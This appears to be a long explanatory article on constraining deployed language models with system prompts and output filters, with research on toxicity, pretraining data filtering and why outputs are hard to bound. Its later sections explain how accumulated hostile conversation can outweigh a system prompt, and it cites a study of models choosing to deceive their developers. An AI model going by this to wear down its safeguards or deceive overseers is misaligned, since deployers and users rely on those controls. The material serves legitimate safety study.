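# Constraining general-purpose language models with prompts and output filters

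## What does it mean to constrain a language model by prompt and filter?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models for general use, and many other companies build products on them, such as a bank's help desk, a tutor for schoolchildren or a shopping assistant. Each product needs only a small part of what the model can do. Developers usually limit the model to that part by giving it written instructions, called a system prompt, and running separate checks, called filters, on its input and output. Neither step changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

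The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that builds the product. The deployer usually had no part in the training.

### From text prediction to an assistant

A model works in tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Four characters of English per token is a common rule of thumb. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw produces a token that marks the end. If $c$ is the text the model starts from and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is

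$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Because the draw is random, the same question can get a different answer each time. A model's output range is the set of all replies it can produce, each with its probability. The formula also shows where each kind of control acts. A system prompt is part of $c$, training changes $P$, and an output filter discards some replies after the model has written them, without changing $c$ or $P$.

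Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Belcic and Stryker note in *RAG vs. fine-tuning vs. prompt engineering* that much of this text comes from the internet. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "Can I get my money back for a cancelled train?", it may well continue with three more questions, because such a line is likely to appear on a page of frequently asked questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using instructions, sample replies and feedback on the model's own attempts. Before developers used post-training, people steered base models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, a method that Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) call fragile.

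Most deployers today start from a post-trained model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 working agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps, often with software tools. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights. Ten teams named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models, which are already assistants when customers get access to them. The term "base model" can mislead here, because Anthropic's prompting guide and LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* both use it for a finished assistant that the customer has not trained further.

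### A refund assistant with five rules

Suppose a rail company wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about refunds. Customer service is a typical use: it was the most common answer (26.5%) when LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, asked 1,340 people in late 2025 what they mainly used agents for. The rail company rents access to a general model and writes a system prompt with five rules:

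1. Discuss only rail travel.
2. Quote only the published refund policy.
3. Promise no money.
4. Stay polite.
5. Hand complaints to staff.

The model underneath can also write sonnets, debug software and argue about elections, and it keeps all of those abilities.

Mu and colleagues define a rule, which they call a "guardrail", as any instruction that someone can judge a model to have either followed or broken. This includes an instruction to respond only in English, but not a general instruction to be humorous. The fourth rule may not meet this definition. The company would do better to write something checkable, such as no insults and no swearing, even at a customer who swears first.

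Five rules is about average for prompts in two public collections of assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where Mu and colleagues found a mean of 5.1. Those assistants are mostly small projects by individual users, and commercial prompts can be much longer. In Pan and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 52% of the deployed agents had system prompts under 500 tokens, while a few had prompts of more than 10,000. In their interviews, the very long prompts typically belonged to products that serve outside clients and need many rules.

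### The path of one message

A customer types: "My train was 70 minutes late. What do I get back?"

The message first goes through an input filter, a separate piece of software that can block it or send it elsewhere. The filter can be anything from a list of banned words to a second language model. Here it finds nothing wrong. The product's software then combines the system prompt, the relevant passage of the refund policy if a search step has fetched one (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the conversation so far, and the new question, in that order. The model receives this as one sequence of tokens and generates a draft. An output filter checks the draft, and the software either shows it to the customer or replaces it with a stock sentence.

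An exchange classifier is a filter that judges the draft together with the conversation that led to it. The context matters for a reply like "Yes, that should work", which can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. Some products use a fallback, which means they pass a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model instead of refusing it.

Recall and false positive rate measure how well a filter performs. Recall is the share of objectionable items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags. If 100 of 10,000 drafts are objectionable and the filter flags 90 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%.

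The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to send the system prompt again with every message. According to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, system prompts made up 69% of input tokens in its records of customers' model calls for March 2026. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, estimated tokens from character counts, and its customers take their infrastructure more seriously than most. Even so, system prompts make up most of the model's input in products like these.

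Control over the path is split among the parties:

| Layer | Who sets it | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Deployer, sometimes also the developer | Stops a message before the model reads it |
| System prompt | Deployer | States the five rules |
| Fetched documents | Deployer | Supply the refund policy |
| Conversation | User | Asks about the late train |
| Model | Developer | Writes the draft |
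| Output filter | Deployer, sometimes also the developer | Blocks or replaces the draft |

The model receives the deployer's and the user's words in the same stream, so it needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. Training gives it a tendency, called the instruction hierarchy, to put the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text that tools return. OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. (OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer"; Anthropic calls it an "operator".) Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey both deployers and users, except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

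One of OpenAI's examples shows why the rail company needs its fourth rule, the one on politeness. If a user asks for a roast, a string of comic insults, the model should generally supply one, because the user's explicit request outranks the default against abuse. A rail passenger who asked for a roast would therefore probably get it. A politeness rule in the system prompt would take priority over that request, because the deployer outranks the user.

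All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. Mu and colleagues point out that the precedence of the system prompt is "not directly programmed but learned", so it can fail through ordinary mistakes as well as manipulation.

### Why deployers write instructions instead of training

The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, in which the deployer trains a finished model further on its own examples, such as several thousand good answers about refunds. This changes $P$ itself. Most deployers still do without it, largely for practical reasons.

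The first reasons to use a prompt rather than fine-tuning are cost and speed. According to Anthropic's guide, fine-tuning takes hours or even days on expensive hardware, while a prompt change takes effect almost at once. If the rail company shortens its claim window, someone only has to edit a line of the prompt. In Yaron's (2025) survey of engineers who build with AI, *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, 70% changed their prompts at least monthly and one in ten did so daily. Fine-tuning also needs many labelled examples, and a company launching its first refund assistant has no past conversations to draw them from.

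A deployer using a closed model can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service, and OpenAI is withdrawing its offer. In May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. A rail company that had tuned GPT-4.1 mini for refunds would lose its version on 14 January 2027, and by then it could no longer train a replacement with OpenAI. It could instead tune a model whose weights are public or use another company's service. Tessl, a software vendor, reported after OpenAI's announcement that Google still offered managed fine-tuning, as did Anthropic through Amazon's cloud.

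The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons. Tuning takes a lot of work, and it has to be repeated for a new model version. Anthropic's guide adds that prompts "usually work across versions without changes", which looks optimistic. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests also become fitted to the quirks of one model, so an upgrade can break a working product. Some teams keep an old model running beside the new one for this reason. Rewriting a prompt still takes much less work than repeating a training run.

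Finally, one model can serve any number of products if only the text differs, without separate training for each. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), the bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own written instructions.

Prompting is more common than fine-tuning in the most recent figures, which come from a survey that Notion ran with Amplify Partners and Vercel in May and June 2026, with 1,053 responses. Asked how they adapt a model's behaviour for their product, 80% of those who answered chose prompting, 49% retrieval and 26% fine-tuning, with multiple answers allowed. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a set of slides from the same survey, reports that 48% had no fine-tuning pipeline. A year earlier, Yaron had found that 41% were fine-tuning. The two surveys drew separate samples, so the fall from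 41% to 26% is weak evidence of a trend, although OpenAI's retreat from fine-tuning is also consistent with a decline.

Other studies found similar results. In LangChain's survey, 57% of respondents did not fine-tune. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) drew on 495 decision-makers at US companies. It ranked prompt design first and retrieval second, and described fine-tuning as "still niche". Tully and Redfern's firm, Menlo Ventures, is an investor in Anthropic. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models without any tuning, though the researchers do not offer this as an estimate for the whole industry. None of these samples is random, and people who answer surveys about AI engineering are probably more likely to fine-tune than the average company.

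Prompting is seldom the only control. Of Yaron's 2026 respondents, 3% said they managed their agents mostly by prompting alone, while 73% had a person approve actions and 60% limited what the agent could access. The survey did not list filters as a separate control, so it doesn't show how many deployers use them.

### Offensive, dangerous, or merely wrong

Objectionable output is text the deployer would not want published in its name. For the refund assistant, this includes very different kinds of failure. The assistant might offend a customer by swearing at them or mocking their accent. It might put a passenger in danger by explaining how to climb down to the track to get a dropped phone. Or it might merely be wrong or off-topic, by giving 60 days as the deadline for a claim when the policy allows 28, or by helping a student with a history essay.

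The last kind sounds the mildest but is in some ways the hardest to prevent. A filter can usually recognise an insult from the words alone, but a false deadline reads exactly like a true one, so the filter can catch it only by comparing it with the policy. The developer can't help much either, because it trains its models against dangerous advice for all its customers at once and doesn't know this company's claim window.

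A model can break the rules in its system prompt even when the user means no harm. In one test case from Mu and colleagues, the system prompt instructs the model to write sales emails and stay off other topics. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, begging for help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, broke the rule by writing the email, though its reply was courteous and harmless. OpenAI's GPT-4o steered the user back to sales.

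Engineers seem to worry about this kind of failure most. Yaron's 2026 respondents could name up to three things they monitor most closely in production, and 37% chose hallucinations (confident false statements) or other incorrect output, compared with 15% for safety or policy violations. The rail company's prompt has a similar emphasis, with four of its five rules guarding against wrong or off-topic answers, one against rudeness, and none mentioning danger. The first rule happens to exclude most dangerous subjects, but it doesn't exclude advice about climbing down to the track, which is still about rail travel. To prevent such advice, the company depends on the developer's post-training and its own filters.

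## Why can a pretrained model produce objectionable text?

The model behind the refund assistant can write insults, phishing emails and wrong deadlines because it learned to write during pretraining by predicting text that contained all of them. Post-training makes such output much rarer.

### What the training objective rewards

In pretraining, software checks how much probability the model gave, at each position in a document, to the token that really comes next. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the tokens of the training text and $\theta$ the model's weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible:

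$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token, which depends on the probability the model gave that token and not on whether the text is true or decent. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

Suppose 100 complaints in the training text begin with the words "The 17:40 never came and the man at the desk was", and that 96 of them continue with the word "helpful" and four with an insult. A model that gives the insult a probability of 4% has an average penalty of 0.17. A model that gives it only 0.01% has an average penalty of 0.37, because its penalty on those four complaints is much larger. Training reduces the average penalty, so it raises the second model's probability of producing the insult.

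The same holds in general. If $q(y\mid c)$ is the share of cases in which token $y$ follows the text $c$, the average penalty after $c$ splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid c)\log P_\theta(y\mid c)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the training text, so training can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real shares and is zero only when they match. The best possible model by this measure is as abusive as the training text in the same circumstances.

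A pretrained model can produce fraud and falsehood for the same reason. An email that opens with "Your parcel is on hold" may well ask for card details, and a post on a forum for people who doubt the moon landings will probably call them a hoax. A model that predicted an honest delivery notice, or a correct account of Apollo 11, would be penalized for getting the next words wrong.

Most documents don't describe their author, so the model has to infer what kind of person is writing from spelling, tone and subject, and continue the text as that person would. To do this well across the whole web, it must be able to write like a nurse, a swindler or a bored teenager. A prompt later gives it the same sort of evidence, so its behaviour resembles a mixture of many authors, weighted by how well each fits the text so far.

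A model can learn to produce a kind of text from only a little of it in the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some basic French from English pages containing only the occasional French phrase. They describe pretraining as giving models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

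### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, produced abusive text without being asked to. These models were pretrained but had not been trained as assistants.

The researchers took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. They counted the roughly 77,000 prompts that scored below 0.5 as non-toxic and about 22,000 as toxic. Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each.

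GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the non-toxic prompts. The figure was 48% for GPT-2 and 60% for GPT-1, an older model trained on books. With toxic prompts, the figure was between 82% and 90% for all five models.

These numbers are the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every prompt were equally risky, GPT-2 could reach 48% with only 2.6% of its continuations toxic. Prompts differ in risk, so the true share must be somewhat higher. The way the prompts were sampled also affects the numbers. Half of the original sentences were toxic but only 22,000 of the prompts were, so at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts are the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. Some of the worst prompts stop at an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". In many of these cases, the human author also went on to write something toxic.

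The models didn't need such prompts, though. With no prompt at all, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of writing something toxic within 25 attempts.

CTRL, one of the five systems, shows how much the preceding text matters. It takes a code for the kind of text to write, and Gehman and colleagues ran it once with the code for web pages and once with the code for Wikipedia. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia version was clearly less toxic. Most of that difference disappeared when the two versions were given the non-toxic prompts, each half a sentence long. The Wikipedia version wrote something toxic for 44% of them, and the web version for 50%.

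The researchers also found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded pages linked from a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 documents came from links on a community that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from a white nationalist one that it had banned. At least 12% of the corpus's news articles came from outlets with low or mixed reliability, counting only articles that had a reliability rating and also appeared in a public replica of the corpus.

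Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways to steer GPT-2 away from toxicity. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | How it works | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2 as released | 48% | 88% |
| Toxicity label | Trains on labelled documents, then puts the "non-toxic" label before the prompt | 44% | 84% |
| Banned words | Sets the probability of listed swear words and slurs to zero | 43% | 81% |
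| Vocabulary shift | Raises the probability of tokens typical of non-toxic text | 39% | 80% |
| More pretraining | Continues training on non-toxic documents | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | 17% | 49% |

PPLM looks best, but it generated only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. Each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with GPT-2's usual 0.2. With 25 continuations, its figure for non-toxic prompts would have been between 17% and 37%, so it may not have done better than more pretraining. The list of banned words gave an improvement of only five points. Much of what the classifier counts as toxic contains no word that would be on such a list.

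Further pretraining also provides the best evidence that the training text is the cause. Continuing training on toxic documents instead raised the figure for non-toxic prompts to 77%.

All of this depends on one classifier, which is not very accurate on short machine-written text. The researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves and agreed with it on 80%. The classifier also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English.

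### Larger models and trained assistants

Larger models are better at predicting text, including abusive text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 models with longer prompts from web documents in 17 languages. Its cleanest comparison was among the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. Their toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion weights and then levelled off. Across unrelated base models, size made almost no difference, presumably because their training data differed so much.

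Post-training reduced toxicity considerably. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score was 0.078 for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and 0.328 for one of the Pythia base models. These two models differ in more than their post-training, but Jain and colleagues found that post-trained models were less toxic across their whole set. The choice of method for training on human preferences made no significant difference.

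The assistants still often produced toxic text. When GPT-3.5 Turbo continued each prompt ten times without OpenAI's filters, at least one continuation was toxic for between 26% and 29% of prompts, depending on how much text exists in the language. Half of those prompts came from toxic documents, so this is a hard test and gives little evidence about how the model would respond to polite customers asking about trains. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

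More recent work on steering has found results similar to those from 2020. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a method that removes the components linked to toxicity from a model's internal state as it generates text. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best version still left a toxicity rate of 28.6%. Stronger intervention lowered toxicity but made the text less coherent.

### Removing knowledge before training

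Most developers remove some objectionable text from the training data before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual content and sensitive personal data. How much such filters remove is usually unknown. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the filters removed or how well they worked.

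In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest open experiments on filtering pretraining data. They wanted a model that knew little about biology that could be used in weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the filtering. The stricter version removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. The milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

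The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better than chance on multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted learning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on text about it, more than ten times as many steps as models with post-training safeguards resisted. Further training on unrelated text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid one of the leading post-training safeguards.

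Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They excluded individual medical tokens from training instead of deleting whole documents, so a mostly harmless page could stay. Training on unfiltered text would take only about one 7,000th of the computing to match their largest model at predicting medical text. When they deleted whole documents instead, the figure was about one 30th. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Token filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because developers' models are far larger than any in these experiments.

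The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on filtered data, could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. This is an important limit for products, because a deployer that fetches documents for its model can reintroduce knowledge the developer removed.

### Removing toxicity before training

Toxicity has proved harder to filter out than knowledge, though early results were encouraging. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared GPT-2 with a model trained on C4, a collection of web text from which a keyword filter had removed pages with vulgar terms and slurs. Only 0.6% of C4 was toxic, about a seventh of the share in GPT-2's data, yet the model trained on it was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2. Filtering C4 further with a classifier reduced the model's toxicity, and stronger filters tended to reduce it more. The *Pretrainer's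 Guide to Training Data*, which used 28 models of 1.5 billion weights, found that toxicity filters lowered the risk of toxic output but also hurt performance on standard benchmarks.

Those studies looked mainly at models straight after pretraining. Products use models after post-training, and there the results can reverse.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. All the models then got the same post-training, which included practice in refusing harmful requests, and afterward they complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then trained them a little further on school mathematics problems, as a customer might do for a tutoring product. After that, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model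 pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%.

Adding material worked better than removing it. When Maini and colleagues put back the milder harmful text, rewritten to explain what was wrong with it, compliance fell to 33.6%. Also adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20.0%. Finally, they inserted a marker throughout harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker wherever text was turning harmful. Compliance was about 8% when software used these predictions to drop the continuations most likely to lead to the marker as the model wrote.

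Members of the same team later varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They started models on safe text alone and added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the base models that never saw these additions were the least safe, and those that got them after 20% or 60% were the safest. Adding them from the start was best only in combination with the marker.

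Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models of about a billion weights on C4 and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%. The amount of clean text stayed the same throughout. Without any intervention, the models got more toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 20%. Once the researchers tried to detoxify them, the order changed. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts:

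| Intervention | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering of the internal state | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Post-training on sample replies | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Post-training on preferences | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The second row is the striking one for anybody who relies on prompts. The instruction began "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content", much like a line in a system prompt. It did almost nothing for the model that had hardly seen any toxic text, and it nearly halved the toxicity of the model that had seen plenty. (On a second set of prompts, the instruction helped both models, but again it helped the one with 4chan data more.)

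Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has fewer dimensions than concepts to store, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. More examples give a concept its own direction, which makes it easier to suppress without damaging anything else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state were slightly better at detecting toxic text in the model trained with 4chan data. For most interventions, the benefit peaked when 4chan data made up around 10% of the training data. Strong steering reduced this model's general ability to predict text more than it reduced the clean model's. These models are very small, trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens, and the right share for a commercial model could be quite different.

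### Facts and habits

Filtering made models durably ignorant of biology and medicine, but it didn't improve their behaviour and sometimes made it worse. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the result depends on what the filter is meant to remove. A technical fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that never sees them can't reconstruct it. Toxicity, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, is a general tendency that needs no precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and it may need to have seen insults to recognise and avoid them.

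They offer this as speculation, but it fits the other evidence fairly well. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than their unfiltered one did, although the two had worried that a model with no medical knowledge might be unable to learn this. An experiment with image generators supports the same idea for content that a model can assemble from parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that generators produced some unsafe pictures even when their training set contained none, apparently by combining elements of harmless ones. Later training on attractive, entirely safe images made unsafe output more common again.

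*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI. The models, again with 6.9 billion weights, had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved systems instead raised it to 51%. After post-training, however, the model trained on these bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is similar to what Li and colleagues found with 4chan.

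On this evidence, developers have good reason to filter out narrow, dangerous knowledge. For abusive language, it seems better to keep some of the text and teach the model that it is abusive than to delete as much as possible. It is unclear how much to keep, since none of these text experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion weights.

Heavy filtering also removes harmless text. The keyword list used to filter C4 discards innocent uses of its terms along with vulgar ones. Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective API could remove writing by African American authors and leave models worse at handling text by people who are not white. Later evidence supports their concern. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* and found that human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they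 reviewed.

Even careful filtering of the training data would not prevent the refund assistant's false deadline. "You have 60 days to claim" may be true of another railway and appear on a page that there is no reason to filter out. A model trained on that page can repeat the sentence to a customer of a different railway.

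## Why is the range of possible outputs hard to bound?

To be certain that the refund assistant would never embarrass it, the rail company would have to know every reply the model could give to every message a customer might send. Nobody can list them all, because there are too many possible replies, the company doesn't choose what customers write, and the model's answer to each message also depends on the conversation so far. Testing helps, but a test of practical size can miss a fault that many customers would later see.

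### Counting the replies

A typical model has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. A reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, takes 100 choices from that vocabulary, so there are $100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}$ possible sequences. Almost all of them are gibberish, but far too many readable ones remain for anyone to check.

The model gives every one of these sequences some probability. At each step it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

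$$P(v\mid c)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The exponential of any number is positive, so no token, and no sequence of tokens, gets a probability of zero. Computers round the very smallest values to zero, but this makes no practical difference. Many developers let the deployer choose the temperature, $T$. Lowering it makes the likely tokens likelier but does not rule out the others. At $T=1$, a token that scores 20 points below the highest-scoring token has a probability of at most two in a billion.

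Truncated sampling rules out some tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90%, so the group is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when it is spread over many. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes nucleus sampling as the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Truncation is meant to improve the writing, because models give a little probability to tokens that make no sense in context. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a suitable cut-off can exclude all of these tokens, though it also excludes some good ones.

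Truncation rules out many replies, but a huge number remain possible. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over human-written text and counted the tokens that remained at each step. Nucleus sampling left an average of 86 tokens when set to keep 90% of the probability, and 211 when set to keep 95%. If a model had 86 choices at each of 100 steps, it could write about $10^{193}$ replies. The real number would be lower, because a few steps with very many choices pull the average up.

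Truncation also selects tokens by probability, not by content. In the same experiment, 8.8% of the tokens that the human writers had used fell outside the 90% group. An objectionable token can easily fall inside it. With a share of 90%, nucleus sampling never removes a token whose probability is above 10%, because the other tokens would add up to less than 90%. If an insult consists of ten tokens, each with a probability of 11% at its step, the model would write it only about once in four billion replies, but truncation would not rule it out. The false deadline is a more ordinary case. If the model gives "60" a probability of 15% where the policy allows 28 days, truncation keeps the wrong number and slightly raises its probability, because the remaining tokens share the probability of the removed ones.

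A deployer could use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. Each input would then have only one reply, but the deployer would still not know which inputs to expect.

### Messages the deployer does not choose

A 100-token customer message can take as many forms as a 100-token reply. The rail company's customers misspell station names, paste in old emails, switch to Polish and lose their tempers.

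Rewording a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording isn't meant to get round a safeguard. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times by a language model. A good result for one phrasing of a question is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when a customer phrases it differently.

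The subject and tone of a message also affect how predictable the reply is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal state that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. The researchers related 15,000 user messages to the model's position along that direction when it replied. How-to questions, technical explanations and tasks with a clear end kept the model in character. It moved out of character when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it about its own nature or asked it to write in a particular voice. Most passengers who want refunds send routine requests, but one who missed a funeral because of a cancelled train may express distress. If the model then moves out of character, its reply is harder to predict from tests with routine questions, although the move is not itself a failure.

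### How a conversation changes the odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a simple model of why earlier text has so much influence. They treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, $P_-$, and a well-behaved part, $P_+$:

$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

Here $s$ is a whole stretch of text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before there is any text to go on. The idea follows from the mix of sources in the pretraining data. Once the model has read some text $c$, the weights change:

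$$\text{odds of the ill-behaved part after }c=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(c)}{P_+(c)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the ill-behaved part is three times as likely as the well-behaved part to produce a sentence, that sentence triples the odds of the ill-behaved part relative to the well-behaved part.

Suppose the odds of the ill-behaved part to the well-behaved part start at 1 to 999, and each hostile sentence in the conversation triples them. After six such sentences the odds are 729 to 999, and a seventh raises them to 2,187 to 999, which gives the ill-behaved part the larger weight. If a system prompt favours the well-behaved part by a factor of 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999,000, and it takes thirteen hostile sentences for the ill-behaved part to gain the larger weight.

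| Hostile sentences | Weight of the ill-behaved part, no system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.07% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 98% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 61% |

The system prompt helps a lot in short conversations. After three hostile sentences, it makes the ill-behaved part about a thousand times less likely than it would be without the prompt. But each hostile sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part, so about six more cancel that advantage. Six more would also cancel the effect of training that made the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer from the start.

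The assistant's own replies also affect the balance. If it answered each hostile sentence politely, and each answer favoured the well-behaved part two to one, the balance (without a system prompt) would tip at the sixteenth hostile sentence instead of the seventh. Wolf and colleagues make the same point about conversations in general. When an assistant declines early on, its refusal stays in the conversation and makes it more likely to decline again.

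Their main theorem is that if the ill-behaved part has any weight $\alpha$ above zero and remains distinguishable from the well-behaved part, then some input makes the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved part alone. The input length that suffices grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. A system prompt raises that length roughly in proportion to its own length, but such an input still exists. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence.

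### How well the mixture model fits

One can split any probability distribution over text into two parts, so the mixture formula alone assumes almost nothing. The theorem also assumes that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved whatever text comes first, and that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text becomes.

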